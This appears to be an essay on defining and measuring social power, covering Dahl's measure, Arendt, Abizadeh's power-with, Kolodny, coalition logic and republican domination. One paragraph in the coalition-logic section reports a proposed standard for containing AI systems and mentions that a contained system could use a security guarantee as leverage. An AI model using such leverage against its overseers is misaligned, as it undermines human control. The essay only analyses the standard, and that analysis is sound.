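# Defining and measuring power that works through the cooperation of others

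## What it means to have power

In social and political theory, power is the capacity of a person, group or organisation to bring about effects that matter to people's lives. Some power rests on an agent's own strength or skill, but much of it works through other people, as when a minister signs an order that civil servants carry out, or a building contractor has workers put up a house. Philosophers, political scientists and game theorists have tried to define this kind of power, and some have tried to measure it, but they haven't agreed on a definition or a measure.

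Suppose a job needs a coordinator and at least one of two specialists. The coordinator cannot finish the job alone, yet most observers would probably call her the most powerful of the three. She can replace either specialist with the other, but the specialists cannot do the job without her, even together.

It is hard to say what people mean when they call the coordinator more powerful than the two specialists. They cannot mean that she achieves more by herself, because none of the three achieves anything alone. They might mean that she can stop the job single-handed, which neither specialist can do, but people who call coordinators powerful usually have in mind what they get done. They need not mean that she gives orders, because the specialists may be friends who happen to want the same thing rather than her employees.

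An agent is anything that has goals and chooses actions, such as a person, an organisation or a machine. An outcome is a state of affairs that may or may not come about, such as the completion of the job, and a goal is an outcome that an agent wants. A helper is another agent whose action contributes to that outcome. A capacity is what an agent could bring about if it chose to. The philosopher Pablo Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* defines an agent's power with respect to an outcome as the extent to which the agent can voluntarily determine whether the outcome occurs. The word "voluntarily" excludes cases that involve no choice, such as water dissolving sugar or a man displacing water when he falls into a pond.

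### A capacity, used or unused

The coordinator keeps her power on days when there is no job to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who calls power "a potentiality that may never be actualized". Lukes had changed his mind since 1974, when he argued against defining power as a capacity because he thought this hid the conflict in which some people exercise power over others.

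An example in the political philosopher Arash Abizadeh's *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025) shows why the later view is attractive. John Stuart Mill deplored the arbitrary power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, and perhaps he refused to use it. He still had it, because he would have got his way if he had wanted to. Abizadeh therefore uses separate tests for having power and for using it. The test for having power to obtain an outcome is whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. The test for having used power successfully includes whether the agent did favour what happened. Suppose a man takes out his wallet to give alms and a thief, seeing it, robs him. The man helped to cause the robbery, but he exercised no power. An undercover police officer who shows a wallet to draw out a known mugger does exercise power, though the hand movements are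 the same.

Resources are also distinct from power. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), called an actor's resources the "base" of his power and described the base as inert. An American president has patronage and a veto, but he must use them, for example by promising a judgeship, to change how a senator behaves. Thomas Hobbes made a similar point about money in Part I of *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that riches joined with liberality are power because they bring friends and servants, while a rich man who keeps his money to himself only attracts envy. The coordinator's address book is also a resource, useful to her only if the specialists answer.

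Getting what one wants does not prove that one has power either. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. Every driver does so, but this does not show that he has power over the traffic, since they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman does have such power if he sends cars left or right at an intersection where most would have gone straight ahead. *Power and Luck* (2012) sets out Brian Barry's more general view that how often events match a person's wishes depends both on his ability to change them and on what would have happened without him, which Barry called luck.

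### Power over outcomes and power over people

Most modern definitions of power fall into one of two families, which Abizadeh (2023) describes as rivals in *The Grammar of Social Power*. In the first, power is a relation between an agent and outcomes, and is usually called power-to. In the second, usually called power-over, power is a relation between agents in which one has the capacity to determine what another does or undergoes.

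Power-to definitions go back to Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which defines a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Peter Morriss, a recent theorist in the same tradition, takes power to be an agent's capacity "to effect outcomes". Bertrand Russell's definition is narrower and counts only the effects that an agent intends. Abizadeh thinks this is too narrow and gives the example of a prime minister who acts without being able to predict what will follow from any of her options, and so intends none of the particular consequences. If only intended effects counted, her office would give her no power over what happens beyond her own act, which seems absurd.

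Hobbes is also, oddly, an early source of the power-over family of accounts. In the *Elements of Law*, written eleven years before *Leviathan*, he reasoned that one man's power resists and hinders another's, so equal powers destroy each other. Abizadeh quotes him as concluding that power is no more than "the excesse of the Power of one above that of another". For example, if two people race for the same apple, the slower one may still be fast, but his speed doesn't get him the apple.

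The best-known definition in this family of definitions comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. He defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* uses another translation, in which people realise their will "even against the resistance of others". The word "even" leaves room for power where nobody resists, provided that the agent could have prevailed if somebody had.

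Dahl dropped the word resistance altogether. A has power over B, he proposed, to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". He then gave this a number. Let w be something that A might do and x a response that B might make. The amount of A's power over B, for that act and that response, is

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w).

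Suppose the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appealed for it on television, and with probability 0.1 if he did not. M is the difference between the two probabilities, in this case 0.3. In Dahl's other example, a student named Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance if Dahl threatens to fail him for not reading it, so M is 0.98. When the two probabilities are equal, M is zero and there is no power. M is negative when the attempt to influence someone makes the desired action less likely, as with a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn.

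Dahl's formula can describe power that is never exercised. One can state both probabilities for a threat that no one ever makes, and M then describes a capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless counts Dahl among those who define power by its actual exercise, and he does speak of successful attempts.

Theorists disagree about how the two families are related. Amy Allen and, in his later work, Lukes treat power-over as a special case of power-to, in which the outcome is somebody else bending to the agent's will. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think that the word "power" has two meanings and that it is a mistake to merge them. According to *Conversation analysis and power*, Pansardi holds that both expressions refer to the same social facts.

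### The coordinator under each definition

On the power-to view, how much power a coordinator has depends on whether a specialist's skill counts among her "present means". Hobbes gave both answers at different times, and *Hobbes and the Question of Power* (Field 2014) traces the change through his books. Field reads the *Elements of Law* slightly differently from Abizadeh. She thinks Hobbes normally used "power" there to mean a person's own faculties of body and mind, and that comparison with others determined only what those faculties could achieve. The book also lists friendship and favour as powers, but when Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal in power, he compares their strength, wit and knowledge, not their friendships. In *De Cive* (1642) he adds that a man is worth only as much as he can do without relying on anyone. By that standard, the coordinator's power includes her own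 abilities but not the specialist's skill.

*Leviathan* reverses this by counting servants and friends as power, "for they are strengths united". Hobbes also counts whatever makes a man loved or feared by many, and even the mere reputation for it, because it brings him "the assistance, and service of many". The sciences are small powers, since few people can recognise them in anyone. Field applies this account to the sovereign. A sovereign whom the people have set up by agreement has no more bodily force than anyone else, and is in effect a coordinator on a very large scale. Soldiers and judges carry out his commands because each believes the others will, and this belief gives him power as real as a conqueror's.

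So the later Hobbes would count the specialists' abilities towards the coordinator's power, though neither his bare definition nor Morriss's requires this. On a strict reading of "to effect outcomes", she has the power only if she could finish the job whatever anyone else did, which makes her powerless. On a more generous reading, a willing specialist counts as a means available to her, so she is powerful, but so perhaps is each specialist who can count on her.

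The power-over view has a different problem. If both specialists are glad to do the job, the coordinator has nobody to overcome. A follower of Weber could reply that we should ask what would happen if they resisted. She could prevail against one unwilling specialist by turning to the other, but if both refused, the job would stay undone. This is useful to know, but it describes her position in a conflict that isn't happening. It leaves out what she can do when both cooperate, which is where her power seemed to lie.

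Dahl's measure does better because it can register power when no one is overcome, but any measure of how far A changes B's behaviour will register less power the more ready B is to help. Leaving one specialist aside, suppose the other comes with probability 0.9 when the coordinator calls him and 0.1 when she does not. M is 0.8, although she has overcome no one. If the specialist becomes keener and comes with probability 0.9 whether she calls or not, M drops to zero. Yet he still cannot do the job without her, and if she calls him and does her part, her chance of finishing is still 0.9.

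One could repair this by measuring the coordinator's effect on whether the job is completed instead of her effect on the specialist's response, but that would no longer measure power over anybody. It would also credit her with the specialist's work. With the keen specialist, the probability of completion is 0.9 if the coordinator takes part and zero if she does not, so the measure would give her a score of 0.9.

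Abizadeh traces the trouble to an assumption he finds as early as Weber, that social power must include the ability to overcome resistance. This assumption confuses having power over someone with having power in spite of them, and it ignores that people also assist one another. Field notes the same gap in the early Hobbes. When two friends join forces, their powers add up, but the formula of excess implies that they cancel. Both accounts lack what theorists call power-with, the capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of others.

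To measure a coordinator's power, we must first decide whose help counts. One specialist might come at once, another might come only for double pay, and a third might be able to do the work but unwilling. Depending on how many of them we count, we could conclude that she is very powerful or that she has no power at all.

Power is also hard to measure. Dahl could almost certainly get each of ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather be in New York. The New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl concluded that any answer to which of them had more power would be arbitrary, because he knew no valid way to combine the number of people affected, the kind of response and the change in probability into one scale. Measuring the coordinator's power raises another difficulty, because any figure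 for what she can achieve includes work that other people do.

Hobbes distinguished the power of a commonwealth, where the powers of many depend on the will of one person, from the power of a faction, where they depend "on the wills of each particular". Unless the specialists have bound themselves to do as she says, the three of them resemble a faction, and the power to finish the job may belong to the group rather than to her.

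## Power with the help of others

Hannah Arendt, a German-born American political theorist, defined power as "the human ability not just to act but to act in concert". A review of her book *On Violence* in Time's *Books* quotes her as adding that it is "never the property of an individual". According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence*, she thought a president is in power only as far as others empower him. Even a dictator needs soldiers who are willing to fire, unless he has an army of perfectly obedient robots. Arendt saw it as a sign of failing power when a government starts to use violence to make its citizens comply.

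In *Reflections on Violence* (The New York Review of Books, 1969), Arendt complained that a long tradition of political thinkers had reduced public affairs to the question of who rules whom, and that this had blinded them to the differences between power, authority and violence. If she is right, three people who do a job together have power even if none of them is in charge. Arendt also thought that acting with others changes what people aim at. In the same essay, she wrote that the ability to act lets people join their peers in enterprises that would otherwise never have entered their minds. The three-person job is simpler, since the coordinator knows what she wants before she calls anyone.

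The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that Arendt's account leaves out the strategic side of power, in which one person imposes his will on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether she treats power as a capacity at all. She wrote that power appears when people act together and "vanishes the moment they disperse". Taken literally, this means that the coordinator and the specialists lose their power every evening when they go home, although one telephone call would bring them back in the morning. On this account, we also cannot say that the coordinator has more power than the specialists, because only the three together have any.

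Trade unions have the kind of power that Arendt described, because workers need one another's help, but they use it to defeat an employer who opposes them, as in Weber's account. Zheng (2022), in *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below*, describes solidarity as an ability that people without money, guns or political influence gain by organising themselves. Zheng quotes the labour anthem "Solidarity Forever", in which the workers boast that without them "not a single wheel can turn".

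### Assistance and resistance in one definition

Abizadeh defines an agent's social power as her capacity, in a given structural context, to effect outcomes with the assistance of some agents, despite the resistance of others. A union organiser, for example, might have the power to win a pay rise with the help of her fellow members, despite her employer's resistance. The structural context would include the law on strikes. If parliament outlawed strikes, she might lose this power even if her own abilities and her colleagues' loyalty stayed the same.

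There may be no agents who resist, as when friends work together, or none who assist, as when a mugger overpowers his victim alone. Unlike Arendt, Abizadeh attributes the power to a particular agent in every case. The definition covers only agential power, which works through an agent's intentional actions. It leaves out elicitory power, by which people get what they want without acting to get it.

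Abizadeh begins his case for the definition by distinguishing power over people from power despite their resistance, two things he thinks Weber and many later writers confused. Someone can have the first without the second. In his 2025 article, Abizadeh imagines a prophet so charismatic that her admirers carry out her wishes for the joy of serving her. She has a great deal of power over them, but if they turned against her, she might have no way to make them obey, because her power depends entirely on their devotion.

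It is harder to find power despite resistance that is not also power over somebody. Suppose a smuggler gets his goods past a customs officer who would have stopped him if she could. She goes on searching other lorries as she would have anyway, so he has not determined what she does. He might still be said to have power over her because she undergoes a defeat, but if every disappointment counts as something that one person makes another undergo, power-over becomes a very broad notion. Abizadeh's argument doesn't depend on this case, since the example of the prophet is enough to show that the two notions differ.

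The next claim is that social power does not require an ability to overcome resistance. Two neighbours can carry a piano upstairs together, though neither could lift it alone. Either could walk away, and the other could not prevent it. A follower of Weber may say that neither neighbour has power here and that each merely has a willing helper. This is partly a dispute about a word, but there are reasons to prefer the wider use. Abizadeh, following Morriss, says we ask who has power for practical, moral and evaluative purposes: to find out whom we should try to influence, to assign responsibility, and to judge social arrangements. Someone who wants the piano moved should talk to the neighbours, and if they carelessly drop it, both are to blame. Both conclusions hold whether or not one neighbour could have forced the other to help.

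Pansardi's view that power-to and power-over refer to the same social facts is a more direct challenge. *Conversation analysis and power* quotes Pansardi as saying that both consist in changing someone else's incentives and obtaining an outcome. This fits a coordinator who pays a specialist to come. It fits less well if the specialist is keen and has already started work when the coordinator arrives. Pansardi could reply that her arrival does change the specialist's incentives, because his work was pointless until she joined in. That seems true, but a person changes other people's incentives in this sense whenever she makes herself useful, and it would be odd to say that this gives her power over all of them.

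Abizadeh then points out that assistance is as much a social relation as resistance is. This is hard to deny, but it's less clear what assistance includes. A henchman who drives the getaway car out of fear of his boss assists in the robbery, and so, presumably, does a taxi driver who doesn't know his passenger has just robbed a bank. Neither shares the robber's goal. If assistance required goodwill, the definition would leave out much of what employers and officials get done through others, so it is better to count any action that contributes to the outcome as assistance.

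Abizadeh holds that power is social when it consists in a relation between agents within a social structure. Since assistance is such a relation, he concludes that a capacity to bring something about with other people's assistance is a form of social power. This follows if one accepts his account of "social", but it does not follow that the power belongs to the individual. Arendt could accept every step and still say that the power to move the piano belongs to the neighbours as a group and not to either of them.

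### One person's part in a joint result

An example in Abizadeh's 2025 article gives a reason for crediting individuals. Three assassins want to push a car over a cliff with a victim tied up in the boot. None of them is strong enough to do it alone, but any two are. All three push, and the victim dies. No single push was sufficient, and none was necessary, because the other two would have been enough. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that none of the three helped to kill him.

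Abizadeh explains this with a test from legal theory called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). An action played a part in an outcome if it belongs to a set of actions that people actually performed, and that set was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that action. (A complete test must also exclude actions that came too late, such as shooting a man who is already dead.) Any two of the three assassins' pushes were enough to move the car. The first assassin's push is a necessary element of two of these pairs, one with the second assassin's push and one with the third's, so Abizadeh calls it a partial cause. Before anyone pushes, the first assassin has some degree of power-with.

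The same test gives a sensible result for the three-person job. If all three people take part, the coordinator and either specialist are enough to finish it. The coordinator is in both of these pairs, and each specialist is in only one. Abizadeh treats an action that belongs to every sufficient set as fully efficacious, so the coordinator's contribution is full and the specialists' contributions are partial.

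Suppose the second specialist stays at home. The coordinator and the first specialist are then the only sufficient pair, and each makes a full contribution. But the coordinator could still have replaced the first specialist, while he could not have replaced her. The test shows who contributed on a particular occasion, which is not quite the same as how much power each person had beforehand. An assassin whose companions would never have pushed could have achieved nothing, however hard he was prepared to push.

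### Three ways of acting with others

Abizadeh distinguishes three ways of exercising power-with. One is joint intentional action, in which people mean to do something together. For example, the two neighbours moving the piano each intend to carry it together, and each adjusts his grip to the other's.

In strategic coordination, each person chooses what to do based on what she expects others to do, but they need not share a plan. Suppose a bookseller and a café owner on the same quiet street both want evening customers. Each stays open late because they expect the other to, though the two may never have discussed it. Each has the power to make late opening profitable, but only with the other's help.

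The remaining form is non-strategic coordination, in which people's actions combine even though nobody chooses based on what the others will do. For example, voters in a secret ballot may together elect a candidate when each votes for the one they like best, without considering how anyone else will vote. In another article, Abizadeh describes a "power of numbers", which a person has when she is among others disposed to act in concert with her, even if she has no power over them.

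Measuring power with the help of others requires care about who is really disposed to help. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, describe a workplace that is voting on whether to unionise. The boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for the union if the proposal fails, so everybody votes against it. Ingham and Kolodny argue that to find out what power a worker has on the day of the vote, we must imagine her voting differently while leaving everything that happened earlier as it was. The boss has still made his threat, so hers would be the only yes vote, and she lacks the power to bring in the union with the others' help. One could argue that she does have this power, because if she voted yes, the most likely explanation would be that the boss had never made the threat, and then the others would vote yes too. Ingham and Kolodny think it would be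 "a cruel joke" for the boss to tell her this.

They don't deny that the workers have the power as a group. A worker loses her job only if she votes yes and the proposal fails, so if they all voted yes, nobody would be fired. But each worker lacks a reason to expect the others to vote yes. An organiser who could give them that reason would have the power to bring in the union with their help, although she would have no more votes than anyone else. Abizadeh's definition can allow for this if the structural context includes the threat and the workers' expectations of one another.

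### How power-with and power-over support each other

Abizadeh also holds that power-with and power-over can each ground the other. The three assassins have power over their victim because they can rely on one another. Workers who make an employer raise wages by striking have power over the employer in the same way. Each striker takes part in exercising that power, even if the strike would have succeeded without her. Abizadeh uses this against Dahl's definition, which requires that the other person would have acted differently without this particular agent's action. If one striker among a thousand had gone to work, the employer would probably have given in anyway. By Dahl's test, she had no power over the employer, and since the same is true of every other striker, none of them did.

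Power over people can also be a way of getting their help. Abizadeh imagines a mafia godfather whose henchmen work out what he would want and do it without being told, even killing a police officer who is building a case against him. He could also give them orders, but his power over them gets him their help either way.

The godfather's power over any one henchman depends, in turn, on other people. The other henchmen, rival gangs and the police all recognise him as the boss, and each of them knows that the rest do. If a single henchman stopped obeying, that henchman would have to reckon with all of them. If all the henchmen stopped at once, the godfather would lose his power over them. Arendt made the same point about dictators, but she used it to deny that power ever belongs to one man, whereas Abizadeh uses it to explain how one man comes to have so much.

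### Partners and patients

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks Abizadeh's definition is too broad. In *Partners and Patients*, Kolodny (2023) points out that it implies that all agential power is social, because it allows both sets of agents to be empty. A woman who lives alone on an island and can lift a boulder satisfies the definition, since she can lift it with the assistance of nobody and despite the resistance of nobody. So does anyone who can do anything by acting. Gilabert's definition would also cover the islander, because it mentions neither helpers nor opponents, but he offers it as a definition of agential power in general.

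Kolodny instead defines an agent's social power with respect to an outcome as her capacity to bring it about with the help of partners, thereby affecting patients. Patients are the people whom the outcome affects, whether they resist it, welcome it or never notice. Kolodny says this definition takes Abizadeh's break with Weber further because it no longer mentions resistance.

The islander has no social power under this definition if it requires at least one patient. The definition must not require partners, because then a man who knocks down a stranger without help would have no social power over him.

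Abizadeh's 2025 article does not cite Kolodny's response, but one of its remarks bears on it. Abizadeh writes that in a social context, even the power to lift boulders depends partly on other people not being disposed to prevent it, for example because of the rules of property. This is a fair point about a farmer clearing his field, since his neighbours could stop him and the law is one reason they don't. It doesn't resolve the case of the woman on the island, unless Abizadeh means that she has no structural context and therefore falls outside the definition. Even then, most of Kolodny's objection would stand, because others could prevent nearly everything that people do in a society, and a man's power to tie his own shoelaces would count as social power.

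Both definitions give the coordinator social power. Suppose the job is to mend a client's roof. By Abizadeh's definition, she can get the roof mended with the assistance of at least one specialist, and if the other tries to stop the work and fails, she does it despite his resistance. By Kolodny's, the willing specialist is her partner and the client is her patient. The client is a patient even if he is delighted, because he will sleep under whatever roof they build. Kolodny's definition therefore covers who has to live with the result, which Abizadeh's does not, but it leaves out whose opposition she could withstand, which Abizadeh's includes.

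Abizadeh's and Kolodny's definitions may give different results for a team whose work affects nobody else. Suppose three friends on a remote hill pile up a cairn too heavy for any of them to build alone, admire it and knock it down again. By Abizadeh's definition, each of them has social power to build the cairn, because each can do it with the others' assistance. By Kolodny's, it depends on whether partners can also be patients. If they can, the friends have social power, since building the cairn tires and pleases them. But then almost any joint work will have patients, because it nearly always affects the people who do it. If partners cannot be patients, the friends have no social power to build the cairn. That seems wrong, since none of them could build it without the others, and building it together is close to what Arendt meant by acting in concert.

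Abizadeh's definition would be better if it required at least one partner or one patient. This would exclude the islander, who has neither, and keep the three friends, who have partners. It would also include a man who drains the village well by himself at night while everyone is asleep. His power to leave the village without water is surely social, because the villagers are his patients under Kolodny's definition. Requiring at least one assistant or one resister would be a natural repair too, and would also exclude the islander and keep the friends, but it would leave out the man at the well, whom nobody helps or resists. For the requirement of a partner or patient to work, a partner has to do something that contributes to the outcome. If staying out of the way were enough, the farmer's neighbours would all be his partners whenever he lifted a stone.

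## Which cooperation counts: guaranteed, likely or merely possible

A beggar sits in front of a thousand people, each of whom could spare £100. If they all gave it to him, he would have £100,000. Abizadeh defines social power as a capacity to effect outcomes with the assistance of others. The beggar needs only assistance to become rich, yet hardly anyone would say he has the power to do so.

His case illustrates an objection to any account of power that counts other people's help:

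1. An agent's power includes what the agent can do with help.
2. For almost any outcome, some set of helpers would be enough to bring it about.
3. Possible help is enough for ability: if those helpers could help, the agent is able to bring about the outcome.
4. Therefore, almost everyone has power over almost everything.

If the conclusion were true, the beggar would have power over as many things as a president does, and we would learn nothing about the coordinator from being told that she is powerful.

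Denying that power includes what one can do with help would avoid the problem, but it would also make the coordinator powerless, along with a minister whose civil servants carry out her every order. It is also hard to deny that, for almost any outcome, some set of helpers would be enough to bring it about. Some outcomes are physically impossible, and help would spoil a few others, such as climbing a mountain alone, but "almost any" allows for these exceptions.

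The usual reply is that possible help from others is not enough for ability. A person's own possible actions count towards what she can do because she decides whether to take them. A pianist can play a sonata tonight even if she is certain to watch television instead. The beggar does not decide whether the crowd gives him money, so the mere possibility that it will does not make him able to raise it.

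### The coordinator's chances

Suppose the coordinator does her own part of the job and calls both specialists. She succeeds if at least one of them comes. If each comes independently with probability 0.5, both stay away with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so her chance of success is 0.75. The table gives her chance of success under several assumptions. It also gives the chance for a specialist who does his own part and needs the coordinator to join him, if she is as reliable as the specialists.

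| Help from the others | Coordinator | Either specialist |
|---|---|---|
| All the others are hostile | 0 | 0 |
| Each helps with probability 0.5, independently | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Each helps with probability 0.9, independently | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Each helps with probability 0.9, but the specialists help or refuse together | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Any possible help counts | 1 | 1 |

If we assume everyone else is hostile, all three people score 0, and if we count any possible help, all three score 1. Neither assumption explains why the coordinator seems more powerful than the specialists. She scores higher only when help is uncertain and the specialists decide independently, because one may then help her even if the other refuses.

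If the specialists are brothers who always take the same side in a quarrel, having two of them is no better than having one. The coordinator then fails one time in ten instead of one time in a hundred, even though each brother is as reliable as before. Her chances therefore depend on how the specialists' decisions are connected as well as on how willing each of them is.

### Power that nobody else can block

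Logicians who study groups of agents often make the most pessimistic assumption about everyone outside the group. They call any set of agents a coalition when they consider its members as acting together. A coalition may have a single member, or it may include everybody. In coalition logic, as Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, presents it, a coalition can enforce an outcome if it has a joint strategy that leads to the outcome whatever the others do. Write s for what the members of the coalition do, r for what the rest do, and o(s, r) for the state that results. The coalition has guaranteed power over an outcome if

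there is an s such that, for every r, the outcome holds in o(s, r).

Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, extends this idea to goals that take several steps to reach.

It is easier to satisfy the condition with its two halves swapped round:

for every r, there is an s such that the outcome holds in o(s, r).

A coalition that meets this condition has a good reply to each thing the others might do, but it may need a different reply each time. Suppose a player wins if she chooses the same side, left or right, as another player, and both must choose at once. She can beat either choice by matching it, but neither left nor right guarantees her a win. Knowing his choice in advance is all she would need to win every time.

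Willing helpers can be in the same position. Suppose the coordinator and a specialist are both eager to start work, but each has forgotten which of two sites they agreed on, and neither can telephone the other. Neither alone can guarantee that they will meet, but as a coalition they can, because a joint strategy can send both to the same site. Coalition logic assumes that the members can coordinate on such a strategy and does not model how they would settle on one.

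Wang sorts coalitions by whether they can enforce an outcome, its opposite, both or neither. A coalition that can enforce both has full control, and one that can enforce neither has full inability. The coordinator and either specialist together have full control over whether the job gets done. The coordinator alone can only ensure that it stays undone, and a specialist alone cannot ensure either outcome. Earlier work treated inability as the absence of ability, so it would not distinguish the coordinator alone from a specialist alone, since neither can ensure that the job gets done.

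This captures part of what sets the coordinator apart, her power to stop the job, but not her power to get it done. It also rates her equal to the two specialists as a pair, who can stop the job by both staying at home but cannot finish it without her.

Wang proposes full inability as a standard for containing AI systems. A contained system should be unable to cause a security breach and also unable to guarantee that none occurs, because it could use that guarantee as leverage. But in coalition logic, every coalition can enforce whatever is bound to happen. If containment made a breach impossible, the system would count as able to guarantee that no breach occurs, and it would fail the test. The standard therefore needs an exception for outcomes that nobody can change.

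Two other rules of coalition logic apply to the beggar's case. The first is that all the agents together can enforce any possible outcome, which is a formal counterpart of the premise that some set of helpers would be enough. The second is that when a coalition can enforce an outcome, so can every larger coalition that contains it. No rule says that a coalition's members can each enforce what the coalition can, so the fact that the beggar and the thousand people in the square can together make him rich does not imply that he can make himself rich.

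Guaranteed power avoids the triviality objection, but it can be too strict. It gives the coordinator no power to finish the job even if both specialists have worked for her for twenty years and never missed a day. It can also be too generous. Lorini, Troquard and colleagues argue in *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes* that ATL and similar logics each leave out at least one of four things a theory of power needs: action, agency, knowledge and goals.

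Lorini and colleagues give the example of a thief at a safe with nobody there to stop him. He has a strategy that opens the safe, because the right combination is among the numbers he could dial. But he does not have the power to open it unless he knows the combination. They therefore build a logic with separate symbols for what each agent believes and wants and for what each coalition brings about. The logic covers only single actions, not plans that unfold over time.

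### Ability and ableness

Morriss distinguishes ability from ableness. Roughly, a person's ability is what she could do under suitable conditions, and her ableness is what she can do in her actual conditions. A pianist on a ship without a piano has the ability to play a sonata but not the ableness. Similarly, a coordinator who is good at running jobs keeps that ability when both specialists on a job move abroad, but she loses the ableness to finish it.

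With this distinction, one can grant that the beggar could become rich if the crowd were generous, without granting that he is able to become rich today. It is doubtful that he has even the ability, since he need only hold out his hat when a generous crowd arrives, whereas a pianist who is given a piano must still contribute her skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for powers that relate an agent to an action, so it counts the power to speak French as an ability but not the power to understand it. Being given money is likewise not an action, though asking for it is.

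In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, Dowding (2008) calls the distinction important but disagrees with Morriss about resources. Morriss calls reducing power to the resources that provide it the "vehicle fallacy". Dowding replies that this is not a mistake if we measure resources relative to what other people have. The power of money, for example, depends on how it is distributed. He concludes that strategic considerations are part of the concept of power.

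Suppose the coordinator can offer a specialist £200 for the day. That will bring him if nobody else wants him, but not if another coordinator offers £300. Her skill, contacts and money are the same in both cases, and only her ableness differs. To find out what she can do, we have to know what her rivals can offer and what the specialist would accept.

### Power that a group has and its members lack

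Philosophers have written about social power in general terms since at least Goldman's *Toward a theory of social power* (1972). Any such theory has to explain how a group's power relates to the power of its members. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, discusses holidaymakers on a beach who see a swimmer in trouble. None of them can save him alone, but they can by linking arms to form a chain.

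Simpson argues that the power to save the swimmer exists before the chain does. If somebody on the beach shouted "Can we save him?", it would be wrong to answer no. We can't always break such a power down into the powers of individuals. Simpson imagines three officials who can launch a nuclear strike only by turning their keys at exactly the same moment, so none of them can wait to see what the others do. Only the three together have the power to launch it.

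If this is right, a crowd can have the power to make a beggar rich even though the beggar has no power to make himself rich. Simpson uses this point to argue that any large enough group of people dominates everyone around it.

His target is Philip Pettit's republicanism, the view that freedom means not being subject to another's will. On this view, a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever she wanted. According to Pettit, one agent dominates another by having an uncontrolled power to interfere in the other's choices. It makes no difference how unlikely the master is to use this power, since the slave still depends on her good will.

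Simpson then imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none could do so alone. Suppose one master wants to interfere and the other two refuse to join her. Simpson says that each of the two who refuse dominates the slave, because if either changed her mind, she would have a partner. The master who wants to interfere does not dominate him, because she has nobody to help her. This result sounds strange, but it follows because what each master can do depends on whether the others are willing, not on whether she is willing herself.

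Now suppose that all three masters are kind. Simpson considers a test from Kolodny, which an agent passes if the interference would happen if she wanted it and everyone else's will stayed the same. No master passes, because each would be alone in wanting to interfere. Simpson thinks the test is incomplete, since it would also imply that the people on the beach have no power to save the swimmer. He adds a second test for people who could act together. A group passes if the interference would happen if every member wanted to interfere by coordinating with the rest, and the will of everyone outside the group stayed the same. The three kind masters pass this test, so Simpson concludes that together they dominate the slave.

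Simpson gives two reasons for accepting this. The slave would still do well to flatter his masters, as he would if he had only one. And nothing protects him except their kindness, which republicans say is not enough. Simpson's more realistic example is a Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system, who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off any single attacker. The villagers have all come to reject caste and would not consider attacking him. They could still do it together if they changed their minds, and Simpson says it does not matter that this is improbable.

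Everyone who lives among other people, including kings and generals, is in the Dalit's position. If Simpson is right, nobody can be free in the republican sense. Republicans would undermine their own account of democracy if they answered that people who have not organised have no joint power. In that account, citizens keep the state from dominating them by being ready to resist it. A country's citizens are not an organisation, and no one can speak for all of them, so their power to resist must also be a power to do something together that they have not yet begun to do.

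Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue. In his argument, as in the objection about the beggar, possible cooperation is enough for power.

### What a group needs before it can act

Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett replied to Simpson in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019). They divide Simpson's argument into ten steps and reject one of them, that groups that could form generally have genuine abilities. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her successfully, but none could do it alone. Lovett and Pettit argue that even two neighbours who both wanted to attack her might be unable to. Each would have to know that the other wanted to, and know that the other knew it. They would also need a plan that both knew about, such as where and when to meet.

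Neighbours chosen at random do not normally know whether the others want to interfere with someone or how they would do it together, and finding out is risky. In a healthy society, a man who asks his neighbour to help him attack a jogger is likely to get into trouble. Lovett and Pettit therefore distinguish between groups that might form and what they call a capable team. The members of a capable team may not want to interfere with anyone, but if they came to want to, each would know that the others did too, and they would know how to go about it.

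A capable team can dominate people without doing anything. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black customer entering a café in a southern American state in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells her to leave, the others will back him up. They dominate her even if none of them tells her to leave.

This answer works well for the jogger but less well for the three masters, who know one another and could agree on a plan in a minute. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may have reason to fear the masters. They say he fears that the masters will probably acquire an ability to interfere, not an ability they already have, and that he is not yet dominated. It seems odd for his freedom to depend on whether the masters have had a short conversation. Lovett and Pettit could avoid this result by counting abilities that a group could acquire in a minute, but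 they would then need to explain why they did not count those that take a week.

In *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, Ingham and Lovett (2019) make a related reply with a game-theoretic model. They say a group can frustrate a person's choice if two conditions hold. First, the person would give up what she wanted to do if the members took the necessary actions. Second, the members would take those actions if each of them preferred to stop her and cared enough about it.

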